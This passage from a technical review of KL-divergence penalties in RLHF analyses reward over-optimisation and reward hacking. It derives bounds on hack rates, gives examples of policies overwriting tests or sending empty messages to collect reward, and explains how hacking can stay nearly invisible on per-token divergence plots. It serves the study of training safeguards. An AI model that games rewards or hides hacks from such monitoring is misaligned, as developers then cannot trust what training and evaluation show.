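provided that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect this to break down when the stages become very short. Bai and colleagues had already tried the idea with people. They trained two assistants on equal numbers of comparisons, one using only their original data and the other a mixture that included responses from later, better-trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second.

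The gold scores came from a reward model rather than people, and it was probably easier to train the proxies to imitate that model than to imitate human judgments. The set-up also leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues warn that the policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so the curves may not hold for models that can.

### The same divergence, different amounts of optimisation

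In RL, the gold score improved and then deteriorated at far higher divergence than in best-of-n. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, a 2026 slide lecture, puts the difference at about ten times. Best-of-n only reweights the starting model's own outputs, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$. In RL, each update builds on the last, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

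When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than the divergence, RL and best-of-n looked much more alike, though RL reached a somewhat higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that, at a given average reward, human judges rated summaries from PPO and best-of-n about equally, even though the PPO policy was further from the starting model. Ten nats of divergence therefore reflects quite different amounts of optimisation in RL and best-of-n. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods, and point out that a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

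### Does a penalty buy more quality at the same divergence?

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the KL penalty itself helps, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. They varied the penalty coefficient, and all the runs followed the same curve of gold score against divergence. A stronger penalty made the divergence, and therefore the gold score, level off earlier, much as stopping the training early would.

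At a given divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy score than runs without one. This makes sense, because the penalty discourages any movement that earns no proxy reward. The gold score showed no measurable improvement, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other RL experiments.

Stopping early can still be valuable. If quality peaks at a KL divergence of 20 nats from the starting model and a run would otherwise drift to 100, a penalty that holds it at 20 keeps the whole gain. As with any other way of stopping, the developer has to know roughly where the peak is.

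Lambert makes a stronger claim in his textbook, that "a higher KL penalty will reduce over-optimization at a given KL distance", though perhaps with more training steps. He cites no experiment for it, and the sentence was still in the September 2026 version. It conflicts with the result in the one setting that Gao and colleagues measured, where a higher penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores at a given KL distance. In his lecture, Lambert calls the penalty the main tool against over-optimisation in practice, which is compatible with the early-stopping result.

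I would not treat that one setting as decisive, though.

The authors suspected that the result was sensitive to hyperparameters. Even in their runs without a penalty, PPO's limit on each update slowed the drift from the starting model. They could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

Later experiments gave mixed results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a language model as the judge and used a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. Reward hacking looked similar with no KL penalty and with coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

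Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference model worked better than keeping it fixed and weakening the penalty on a schedule ($\beta$, $\beta/2$, $\beta/3$, ...). In theory, both methods should produce the same policy. Each completed round of resets multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so $i$ rounds multiply it by $e^{ir/\beta}$, as would a single round at $\beta/i$. The researchers suggest that resets did better because each one keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable. In summarisation runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, taking more steps between resets also gave more gold reward at a given divergence. So the gold score can depend on the route a policy takes as well as its divergence, even if simply raising $\beta$ doesn't improve the trade-off.

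*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) proposes keeping the policy to responses like those the reward model saw in training, instead of keeping it close to the starting model. Policies trained this way avoided over-optimisation at larger divergences than those at which KL-penalised policies began to fail. The comparison is the paper's own, but it fits Gao and colleagues' explanation for the fall in quality. The reward model is reliable only on some kinds of text, and limiting the KL distance from the starting model is only a rough way to keep the policy to them.

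### Other algorithms and other model sizes

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality also fell at high divergence with direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods, even though these have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, on the Reddit summarisation data with three such methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC), at three sizes and seven values of $\beta$. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Runs with loose limits on divergence often did best after only a quarter of the data, then declined.

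The RL curve of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence itself. But a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The data support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but aren't enough to determine which formula describes it.

Over-optimisation depended on both the method and the size of the model. IPO, whose loss aims for a fixed margin between the better and the worse response, over-optimised less than the other two methods, and hardly at all with the largest model. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, reached much higher divergences at the same settings, and its quality began to decline almost at once.

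Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length alone predicted how much the policy had raised its probability. Length was a better predictor in small models and under small KL budgets. They suggest that a policy with little room to change relies on the simplest feature that separates good responses from bad. If so, a strict KL budget may prevent gibberish but still encourage padding.

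Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, give the clearest warning against reusing one model's KL budget for another. They used the same summarisation task and the same three sizes of Pythia, but trained with RL and replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness, which needs no reference model. At a low learning rate, the 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter models moved steadily away from their starting points without collapsing. The 2.8-billion-parameter model reached similar divergences but over-optimised severely. It failed to beat its starting point at any bonus strength they tried, even at half that learning rate. With an ordinary KL penalty, the same model trained stably at a learning rate ten times higher.

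The randomness bonus seems to have done little good. The 1-billion-parameter model did about as well with the bonus set to zero, and randomness was increasing in the runs that went wrong. Çağatan and Akgün note that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and so pulls it back, whereas the bonus rewards the policy more for writing things it considers unlikely. Much tighter clipping of the updates didn't fix the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Reversing the sign of the bonus, so that it rewarded predictability, prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

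These results differ from the earlier ones on how model size matters. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. In the direct-alignment runs the smallest Pythia model was the most fragile, while here it was the middle-sized model. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration with only one random seed, so the middle-sized model's odd behaviour could be partly luck, although it failed at all six strengths of the bonus.

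## What does a limit on KL divergence guarantee about reward hacking?

A small enough limit on KL divergence guarantees that a model can't often do something its reference model almost never does. If the reference model produces a hack once in a million responses, a limit of 1 nat restricts how often the trained model can produce it, but the 14 to 18 nats of Stiennon and colleagues' final summarisers would allow it in every response. A KL penalty also doesn't distinguish a hack from a correct answer that earns the same reward. If the reference model already hacks now and then, the best policy under the penalty may hack much more often.

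### No KL budget makes a flawed reward safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give the strictest definition of a safe proxy in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the first reward and lower the second. They proved that on any set of policies with some "volume", two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

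One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1 point, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, no change to the list raises one score and lowers the other. If the robot can choose at random, a change can do both. Cleaning the attic and kitchen nine days in ten scores an average of 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward. Switching to cleaning only the attic every day, which scores 1 on both, raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Language models choose at random, so the theorem applies to them.

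The proof uses the fact that a policy's average reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each state. Unless two rewards increase in exactly the same direction, some small change to almost any policy raises one and lowers the other. However small the limit on KL divergence from the reference model, the policies within it form a region with nonzero volume, so the theorem still applies.

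A KL limit bounds how much true reward training can lose. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality caps the loss at $\sqrt{D/2}$ for a divergence of $D$ nats. The cap is 0.07 at 0.01 nats, but at 2 nats it reaches 1, which is the full range of the reward, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Skalse and colleagues also showed that a finite list of policies always allows some proxy that is safe without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for that result. The result is little help here, because training can adjust a language model's probabilities almost continuously. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts pairs of policies that no training run would produce. They conclude that developers must prevent hacking by restricting the possible policies or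 limiting optimisation. A KL penalty is meant to do this, so it matters how much behaviour a given KL budget still allows.

### A bound on rare behaviour

Suppose the reference model hacks with probability $p$, the trained model hacks with probability $q$, and the divergence between them is $D$ nats. A limit on $q$ follows in three steps.

1. Sort all responses into hacks and non-hacks. Sorting discards information about how the two models differ, so the divergence between the sorted outcomes can't exceed $D$:

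$$D \ge q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

2. Rearrange the right-hand side as

$$q\log\frac{1}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1}{1-p} - H(q),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. It is never more than $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

3. Drop the middle term, which is never negative, and replace $H(q)$ with $\log 2$. Solving for $q$ gives

$$q \le \frac{D + \log 2}{\log(1/p)}.$$

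The table applies the formula to hacks of three degrees of rarity.

| Divergence | Reference hacks 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 25% | 12% | 6% |
| 3 nats | 53% | 27% | 13% |
| 10 nats | no limit | 77% | 39% |
| 18 nats | no limit | no limit | 68% |

For a one-in-a-million hack, the formula puts no limit on the hack rate once the divergence passes about 13.1 nats. The simplification in step 3 raises the limit only slightly at these divergences. Solving the inequality in step 1 exactly gives a limit of 9.5 per cent instead of 12 at 1 nat, and 76 per cent instead of 77 at 10 nats.

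Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the expression in step 1 as the smallest divergence at which a policy can reach a given success rate with a verifier. The same result applies if "success" means hacking. The policy that reaches a given hacking rate with the least divergence multiplies the probability of every hack by the same factor. A policy that always hacks needs a divergence of at least $\log(1/p)$, which is 13.8 nats when $p$ is one in a million.

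These are worst cases, in which all of the policy's allowed divergence comes from hacking. A real policy also diverges through better answers, changes of style and drift that doesn't raise reward, so it may hack far less than the bound allows. But reported divergences are averages over prompts, and a policy can concentrate its hacking on a few prompts. A policy with an average divergence of 1 nat could hack every time on 7 per cent of prompts and behave exactly like the reference model on the rest.

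Using the bound also requires knowing $p$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a hack occurs less than once in a million responses, a developer would have to sample about 3 million responses and find none. They would also need a reliable way to recognise the hack, and if they had one, they could build it into the reward.

### Long reasoning traces

The bound uses the total divergence of a response, so it is very weak for long chains of reasoning. In the earlier example, a 10,000-token response had a total divergence of 100 nats. At that divergence, the bound guarantees a hacking rate below 50 per cent only if the reference model hacks less than once in $10^{87}$ responses.

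A hack may also need very little divergence per token. Suppose the early part of a coding model's reasoning determines whether it fixes a program or overwrites the tests. The reference model overwrites them only one time in a million, but does so competently. A policy that always overwrites them and otherwise copies the reference model has a divergence of 13.8 nats. Over 10,000 tokens this averages 0.0014 nats per token, which would be hard to notice on a plot of per-token divergence.

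Whether the change raises the objective depends on β. At β = 0.04, the penalty for 13.8 nats is 0.55. If the verifier gives 1 point for passing the tests and the policy would otherwise fail, always hacking raises the objective.

### What the penalty does when rewards are 0 or 1

The best possible policy under a KL penalty follows Ziegler and colleagues' formula. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* derives it by treating the reward as evidence that updates the reference model. For a single prompt, define

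$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logs gives $r(y) = \beta\log\pi^*(y) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the penalised objective cancels the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

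The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the divergence from $\pi^*$ is zero. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

With a verifier that gives 1 or 0, this optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, before rescaling. Accepted hacks and correct answers therefore keep the relative frequencies they had in the reference model. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) defines the *hack fraction* as the probability that a rewarded response is wrong, averaged over prompts. At the optimum, it equals the reference model's hack fraction for every positive β.

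Suppose the reference model answers a prompt correctly 10 per cent of the time, produces an accepted hack 1 per cent of the time and fails the other 89 per cent. The hack fraction among accepted responses is then 1 in 11. At β = 1, the weight of each accepted response is multiplied by $e$, or 2.72, so the weights become 0.272 for correct answers, 0.027 for hacks and 0.89 for failures. Dividing these by their sum, 1.189, gives the first row below the reference model. The other rows are calculated in the same way.

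| β | Correct | Hacks | Rejected | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference model) | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0 |
| 1 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 74.9% | 0.08 nats |
| 0.25 | 79.2% | 7.9% | 12.9% | 1.6 nats |
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.04% | 2.2 nats |
| 0.04 | 90.9% | 9.1% | about 1 in 9 billion | 2.2 nats |
| 0.001 | 90.9% | 9.1% | practically none | 2.2 nats |

A strong penalty makes hacks and correct answers rarer in the same proportion. Lowering β below about 0.1 changes almost nothing, because the optimal policy already passes the verifier nearly every time. A coefficient of 0.04 or 0.001 therefore barely constrains the policy. *Tulu 3* gives 10 points for a correct answer, so its β of 0.05 corresponds to 0.005 on a scale where a correct answer earns 1 point.

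The divergence also stops growing as β shrinks. Dymetman shows that the optimum approaches the reference model with all its rejected responses filtered out, and that the divergence of this filtered model is the negative log of the reference model's acceptance rate. That is 2.2 nats if 11 per cent of the reference model's responses are accepted, and 6.9 nats if one in a thousand is. At β = 0.04, the optimum would produce rejected responses at least half the time only if the reference model's acceptance rate were about 1 in 72 billion or lower.

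Keeping the reference model's hack fraction does not prevent frequent hacking on prompts where the reference model hacks more easily than it solves the problem. If it solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts and hacks it once in 1,000, 91 per cent of its accepted responses are hacks, and at a small β the optimum hacks 91 per cent of the time. If we add an easy problem that the reference model solves 50 per cent of the time and hacks 0.5 per cent of the time, hacks make up 1.2 per cent of its accepted responses across an equal number of attempts at each problem. For the small-β optimum, they make up 46 per cent. The hack fraction on each problem is unchanged, but the optimum passes the hard problem much more often than the reference model does, mostly by hacking.

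Li and colleagues therefore compute the share of accepted responses that are hacks for each prompt, then average across prompts. They train a small transformer on single-digit multiplication, where pure filtering would raise the share pooled over all accepted responses by 5.7 percentage points. Developers who report only the pooled share can't tell this effect from a change in how the model solves each problem.

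With 0/1 rewards, GRPO's normalisation weakens the KL penalty by at least half. It divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is at most 0.5, reached when half the responses pass. The gap between an accepted and a rejected response therefore grows from 1 to at least 2. When 11 per cent of responses pass, the standard deviation is 0.31 and the gap is 3.2, so a β of 1 at first restrains the policy only as much as a β of 0.31 would without normalisation. Normalisation doesn't separate hacks from correct answers, because every accepted response in a group gets the same advantage. Li and colleagues note that the hack fraction stays fixed under any update that multiplies each response's probability by a function of its reward alone.

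Real training adjusts weights that all prompts share, and it may stop well short of the optimum, so actual hack fractions can rise or fall. A neural network may also be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman argues that training with a small β may then settle on a few accepted responses instead of keeping the whole mixture. The formula is still a useful baseline because it shows that the KL term itself does not favor a correct answer over an equally rewarded hack.

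### Rewards without a ceiling

Another problem is that reward models can give scores much higher than any they gave in training. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and consider how often the reference model would produce responses with very large errors. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$, and light-tailed if that probability shrinks at least exponentially, as it does for a normal distribution.

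With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of responses scoring above it to $c/t$. These responses score at least $t$, so they add about $c$ to the average reward. The divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr_{\text{ref}}(\text{score} > t)}.$$

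For a heavy-tailed reward the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the whole expression goes to zero as $t$ rises.

For example, suppose the reference model's chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy that produces scores above 1,000 one time in a hundred raises the average score by at least about 10 points with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that produces scores above a million one time in 100,000 raises the average by as much with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the reference model's scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the first policy would need a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

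Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model, apart from rare responses with extremely high proxy rewards. If true quality is light-tailed, its average can't change much at such a small divergence. The proxy reward goes to infinity while the policy ends up no better than the model it started from. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

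The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think a KL penalty with a fixed β would more likely make both reward and divergence grow. They worry more about a fixed cap on divergence, or a controller that keeps divergence near a target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. Once divergence reaches the cap or target, a policy can reduce it by giving up some true quality, then use the room this frees to make its rare hacks more extreme.

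The result is much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that average true quality then grows without limit as β shrinks, provided that quality is also light-tailed and has no maximum. This can fail without independence. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but it is large for middling responses and absent for very good or very bad ones. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then doesn't keep raising quality, because the highest scores come from middling responses with large positive errors.

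They also tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores looked light-tailed on random tokens. Starling's looked light-tailed on text from a Llama chat model but were ambiguous on random tokens. A search for token sequences that Starling would overrate found none that a policy could exploit without a large KL divergence. Producing the best of them 1 per cent of the time would have required a divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, but these results suggest that heavy tails don't explain the falls in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward models' errors are related to quality, so that the responses with the largest errors also tend to be bad.

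A 0/1 verifier rules out catastrophic Goodhart because no response can score above 1. A few extreme responses therefore can't raise the average reward from 0.11 to 0.9, and the policy has to change what it does on most attempts. But the invariance of the hack fraction still applies, and a verifier's errors depend heavily on whether the answer is correct, since only a wrong answer can be falsely accepted. The heavy-tailed case could return if developers reward something open-ended, such as a program's speed or a trading agent's profit. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping such a reward makes it bounded, but a trading agent's reward would then no longer distinguish between gains, or between losses, beyond the clipping limits.

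### When the reference model is only an imitation

The event bound depends crucially on the reference model's hack rate $p$. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this rate is not necessarily tiny, even if the people who wrote the training data would never behave that way. A pretrained language model predicts what people would write. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor has to assign some probability to things that people would never do, because its data don't rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then increase that probability.

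In the simplest example, a trusted person never takes some action, but a model trained to imitate that person takes it with a small probability. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person. Limiting divergence from the imitator therefore doesn't limit divergence from the person.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

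1. Take any hypothesis about how people behave, and choose a simple event that has never happened.
2. Modify the hypothesis so that it makes the same predictions until the event happens, and afterwards predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
3. The modified program needs only a few extra instructions, to recognise the event and search for high-reward actions. If these take $k$ bits, the new hypothesis starts with at least $2^{-k}$ times the weight of the original.
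4. No amount of data can lower that ratio before the event, because the two hypotheses have made identical predictions so far.
5. A policy that waits for the event and then maximises reward therefore has a divergence of at most about $k\log 2$ nats from the predictor, however long it continues.

If the extra instructions take 50 bits, the limit is about 35 nats for the rest of the policy's existence. More training data helps only by raising the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly. The danger also depends on the assumptions that nearly maximal reward requires bad behaviour and that the policy is capable enough to find it. The ideal predictor can't be computed, so the theorem doesn't directly describe any existing model.

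Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model. They trained a policy to play a teacher talking to a student, also simulated by Mixtral, and rewarded it when a classifier judged the student's replies positive. They designed the policy so that its total KL divergence could not exceed a set limit, either 10 or 20 nats, in each 256-token conversation. They had first tried an ordinary per-token penalty but found no coefficient that worked, because weak penalties no longer constrained the policy once it found a high-reward strategy, and strong ones kept it from learning at all.

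With a budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to send empty messages, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and silence from the teacher tended to produce silence from the student. The policy used most of its budget on the first few empty messages. Mixtral itself then predicted more of them, so continuing added little divergence. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, a one-time change that fitted more rewards into each conversation. With 10 nats, the policy also moved towards silence, but less reliably, and its budget was too small for the change in spacing. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the 20-nat policy 89 per cent of the time and to the 10-nat policy 85 per cent of the time.

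A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour that appears in 1 in 22,000 conversations universal. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond to a student with silence, and conclude that the policy was probably more than 10 nats away from human behaviour. When they lengthened the conversations but kept the limit on total divergence fixed, the share of empty messages stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and rose with a limit of 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. They therefore advise developers to track total divergence instead of divergence per token.

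The experiment supports the idea that a policy can diverge sharply once to start a simple, unlikely pattern, then continue it with little further divergence. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't test whether strategies for nearly maximal reward are simple in general. The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because it had learned too little.

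Their proposed remedy is to use a *pessimistic* imitator as the reference model. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the person. The probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help. Nobody knows how to build a good approximation for language models, so this remedy remains untested.

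### Chi-squared penalties

Several researchers propose keeping the reference model but replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio minus 1 rather than the log of the ratio. If the policy makes a response a million times more likely, that response contributes 13.8 to the KL average and about a million to the chi-squared average, so a chi-squared penalty discourages extreme changes much more strongly.

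One reason to limit KL divergence is that learned rewards are least reliable on responses that the reference model rarely produces. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) describes a case with three responses, of which the first is the best. The data compare it with the second response 1,000 times and with the third only once. There is a 27 per cent chance that the single comparison goes the wrong way. If it does, standard training run to completion gives the third response an infinitely higher reward than the first.

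*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the chi-squared divergence tracks how well a reward model's accuracy on the reference model's responses carries over to a new policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues combine it with the KL divergence in a variant of DPO that changes one function in the loss. With rewards between 0 and $R$, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. Under the combined penalty, the limit is about $1 + R/\beta$. They prove that their method does nearly as well as any policy that the preference data cover adequately, whereas ordinary DPO may need data that cover every policy it could choose.

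The guarantee assumes that human choices follow the standard preference model, that the language model can represent the optimal policy, and that rewards are bounded. It addresses errors caused by too little data, but a verifier bug is a different kind of error that more data doesn't remove.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, cover a wider range of errors. They define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's own behaviour, and reward hacking as optimising such a proxy until the true reward falls below the reference policy's. If the correlation is $\rho$, they prove that

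$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where each $\Delta$ is the policy's gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of that reward. The argument splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a part unrelated to it. The chi-squared divergence limits how much of the gain can come from the unrelated part.

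In the earlier example, with 10 per cent correct answers and 1 per cent hacks, the correlation between passing the verifier and being correct is 0.95. The formula gives these guarantees:

| Policy | Actually correct | KL | Chi-squared | Guaranteed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Small-β optimum | 90.9% | 2.2 nats | 8.1 | at least 71% |
| Always hacks | 0% | 4.6 nats | 99 | nothing |

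The policy that always hacks has about twice the KL divergence of the policy that is mostly correct, but twelve times the chi-squared divergence. A developer who measured the correlation on reference samples could compute the guarantee without checking the trained policy's answers. The theorem doesn't ensure that any policy will have a useful guarantee, and it applies only if the reference policy has some chance of doing anything the trained policy does.

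The hack fraction remains invariant when the divergence is changed. A formula Huang and colleagues use for the optimum implies that under their combined penalty, as under KL, a response's gain in probability depends only on its reward, so correct answers would still outnumber hacks by 10 to 1 in the example.

The combined penalty matters much more when every accepted response is rare. Suppose the reference model can't solve a problem but hacks it one time in a million. At β = 0.04, the KL-penalised optimum hacks essentially every time, while the optimum under the combined penalty hacks about 23 times in a million. But if the one-in-a-million response were a correct solution, the combined penalty would limit it to the same rate.

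Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend measuring divergence over the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. In a simulation of insulin treatment, policies that chose nearly the same doses as the reference policy still led to very different blood glucose levels, because small differences in dose accumulated. The two measurements are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

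They compared the penalties in five environments, choosing the best coefficient for each and training with five random seeds. In the insulin simulation, penalising differences in actions did not improve on the reference policy with either divergence, but penalising differences in the situations reached gave large gains. The RLHF test used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. Training with the KL penalty scored 16.81, and training with the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so in the one environment with a language model, having a penalty mattered far more than which divergence it used.

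## Which training recipes for reasoning models weakened or dropped the penalty?

ByteDance, StepFun, Mistral and JetBrains have published recipes for reasoning models without a KL penalty. DeepSeek and Ant Group kept the penalty for at least part of their training, but they used very small coefficients and reset the reference model, which let the policy move far from its starting point.

### From 0.04 to 0.001 at DeepSeek

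DeepSeek set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.04 for the 7-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeekMath*, which answered maths problems in at most 1,024 tokens. The problems had known answers, but DeepSeek scored responses with a trained reward model. In a test on a smaller model, the reward model's graded scores had worked better than reinforcing every correct answer equally and ignoring wrong ones. The original argument for a penalty still applied, because a reward model can score unfamiliar text wrongly.

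*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that DeepSeek trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only with reinforcement learning, while R1 also learned from example answers between rounds of reinforcement learning. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used rules instead of a learned reward model, because it had found learned reward models prone to reward hacking in large runs. The rules compared final answers with known ones, ran test cases on code, and checked that the reasoning was inside the required tags. DeepSeek set the KL coefficient β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, to balance exploration against stable training.

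The KL coefficient fell by a factor of 40, but R1-Zero's maximum response length was 32 times that in *DeepSeekMath*, and later 64 times. Both recipes divide rewards by the standard deviation within each group, so their penalties are in the same units. The table shows the penalty on a maximum-length response if the policy differs from its reference model by 0.01 nats per token.

| Run | Longest response | Divergence | β | Penalty, in standard deviations of reward |
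|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | 1,024 tokens | 10 nats | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| R1-Zero, to step 8,200 | 32,768 tokens | 328 nats | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| R1-Zero, after step 8,200 | 65,536 tokens | 655 nats | 0.001 | 0.66 |

Most responses are shorter than the limit, and the two policies may have drifted by different amounts per token. Still, the lower coefficient may mostly compensate for longer responses.

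The resets probably loosened the constraint much more. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 intervals of 400, and the penalty applied only to movement within the current interval. Suppose the policy moved 1 nat in each interval. If it always moved in the same direction, the distances $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ would add up, and the final policy would be about $26^2 = 676$ nats from DeepSeek-V3-Base. If the directions were unrelated, it would be closer to 26 nats away. Both figures use the small-shift approximation, which may fail over such distances.

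According to the theory behind the resets that Ackermann and colleagues tested, 26 intervals at a β of 0.001 would lead to the same policy as one long run at about 0.00004 if training reached the optimum in every interval. R1-Zero almost certainly stopped well short of the optimum each time, so this calculation gives only the limit of what the penalty allowed.

*DeepSeekMath* had also described resetting the reference model, but at each reset DeepSeek trained the reward model further on samples from the current policy. This could keep the reward model accurate on the text the policy was now writing. R1-Zero did not need this retraining because its rewards came from rules instead of a reward model.

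DeepSeek used learned reward models in the last stage of R1's training to make the model more helpful and less harmful on general prompts. The stage lasted 1,700 steps and kept most of the earlier settings, presumably including β and the resets. DeepSeek added the preference-based rewards only for the final 400 steps, because it had found that more training on them could lead to reward hacking. It relied on stopping early rather than on a stronger penalty. Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that little is lost by doing this, since in their runs a penalty behaved much like early stopping.

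DeepSeek also used unusually loose clipping in R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, setting the clip ratio to 10, where 0.2 is a common default. A token's probability could grow elevenfold within an update before clipping applied. The lower limit was −9, so it never applied, because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. DeepSeek warned that a lower clip ratio could cut off the training signal from many tokens.

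### The recipes that removed the term

*DAPO*, a March 2025 paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL term from GRPO. The team trained Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 maths problems. They had a language model rewrite questions so that all the answers were whole numbers, which made the verifier less likely to misread them. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and -1 for a wrong one. The trained model scored 50 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

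The team justified removing the penalty in one short paragraph. They argued that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started. A model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move a long way, so they considered the restriction unnecessary. Their breakdown of the improvement from 30 per cent with ordinary GRPO to 50 per cent lists five other changes but not the removal of the penalty, so it doesn't show whether the removal helped.

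The same team complained that DeepSeek had left key training details out of its R1 report. The coefficient and the reset schedule come from a later revision of that report. Developers who dropped the penalty in March 2025 therefore probably didn't know that DeepSeek had been updating its reference model throughout training. They were comparing no penalty with the fixed-reference version in the original GRPO paper.

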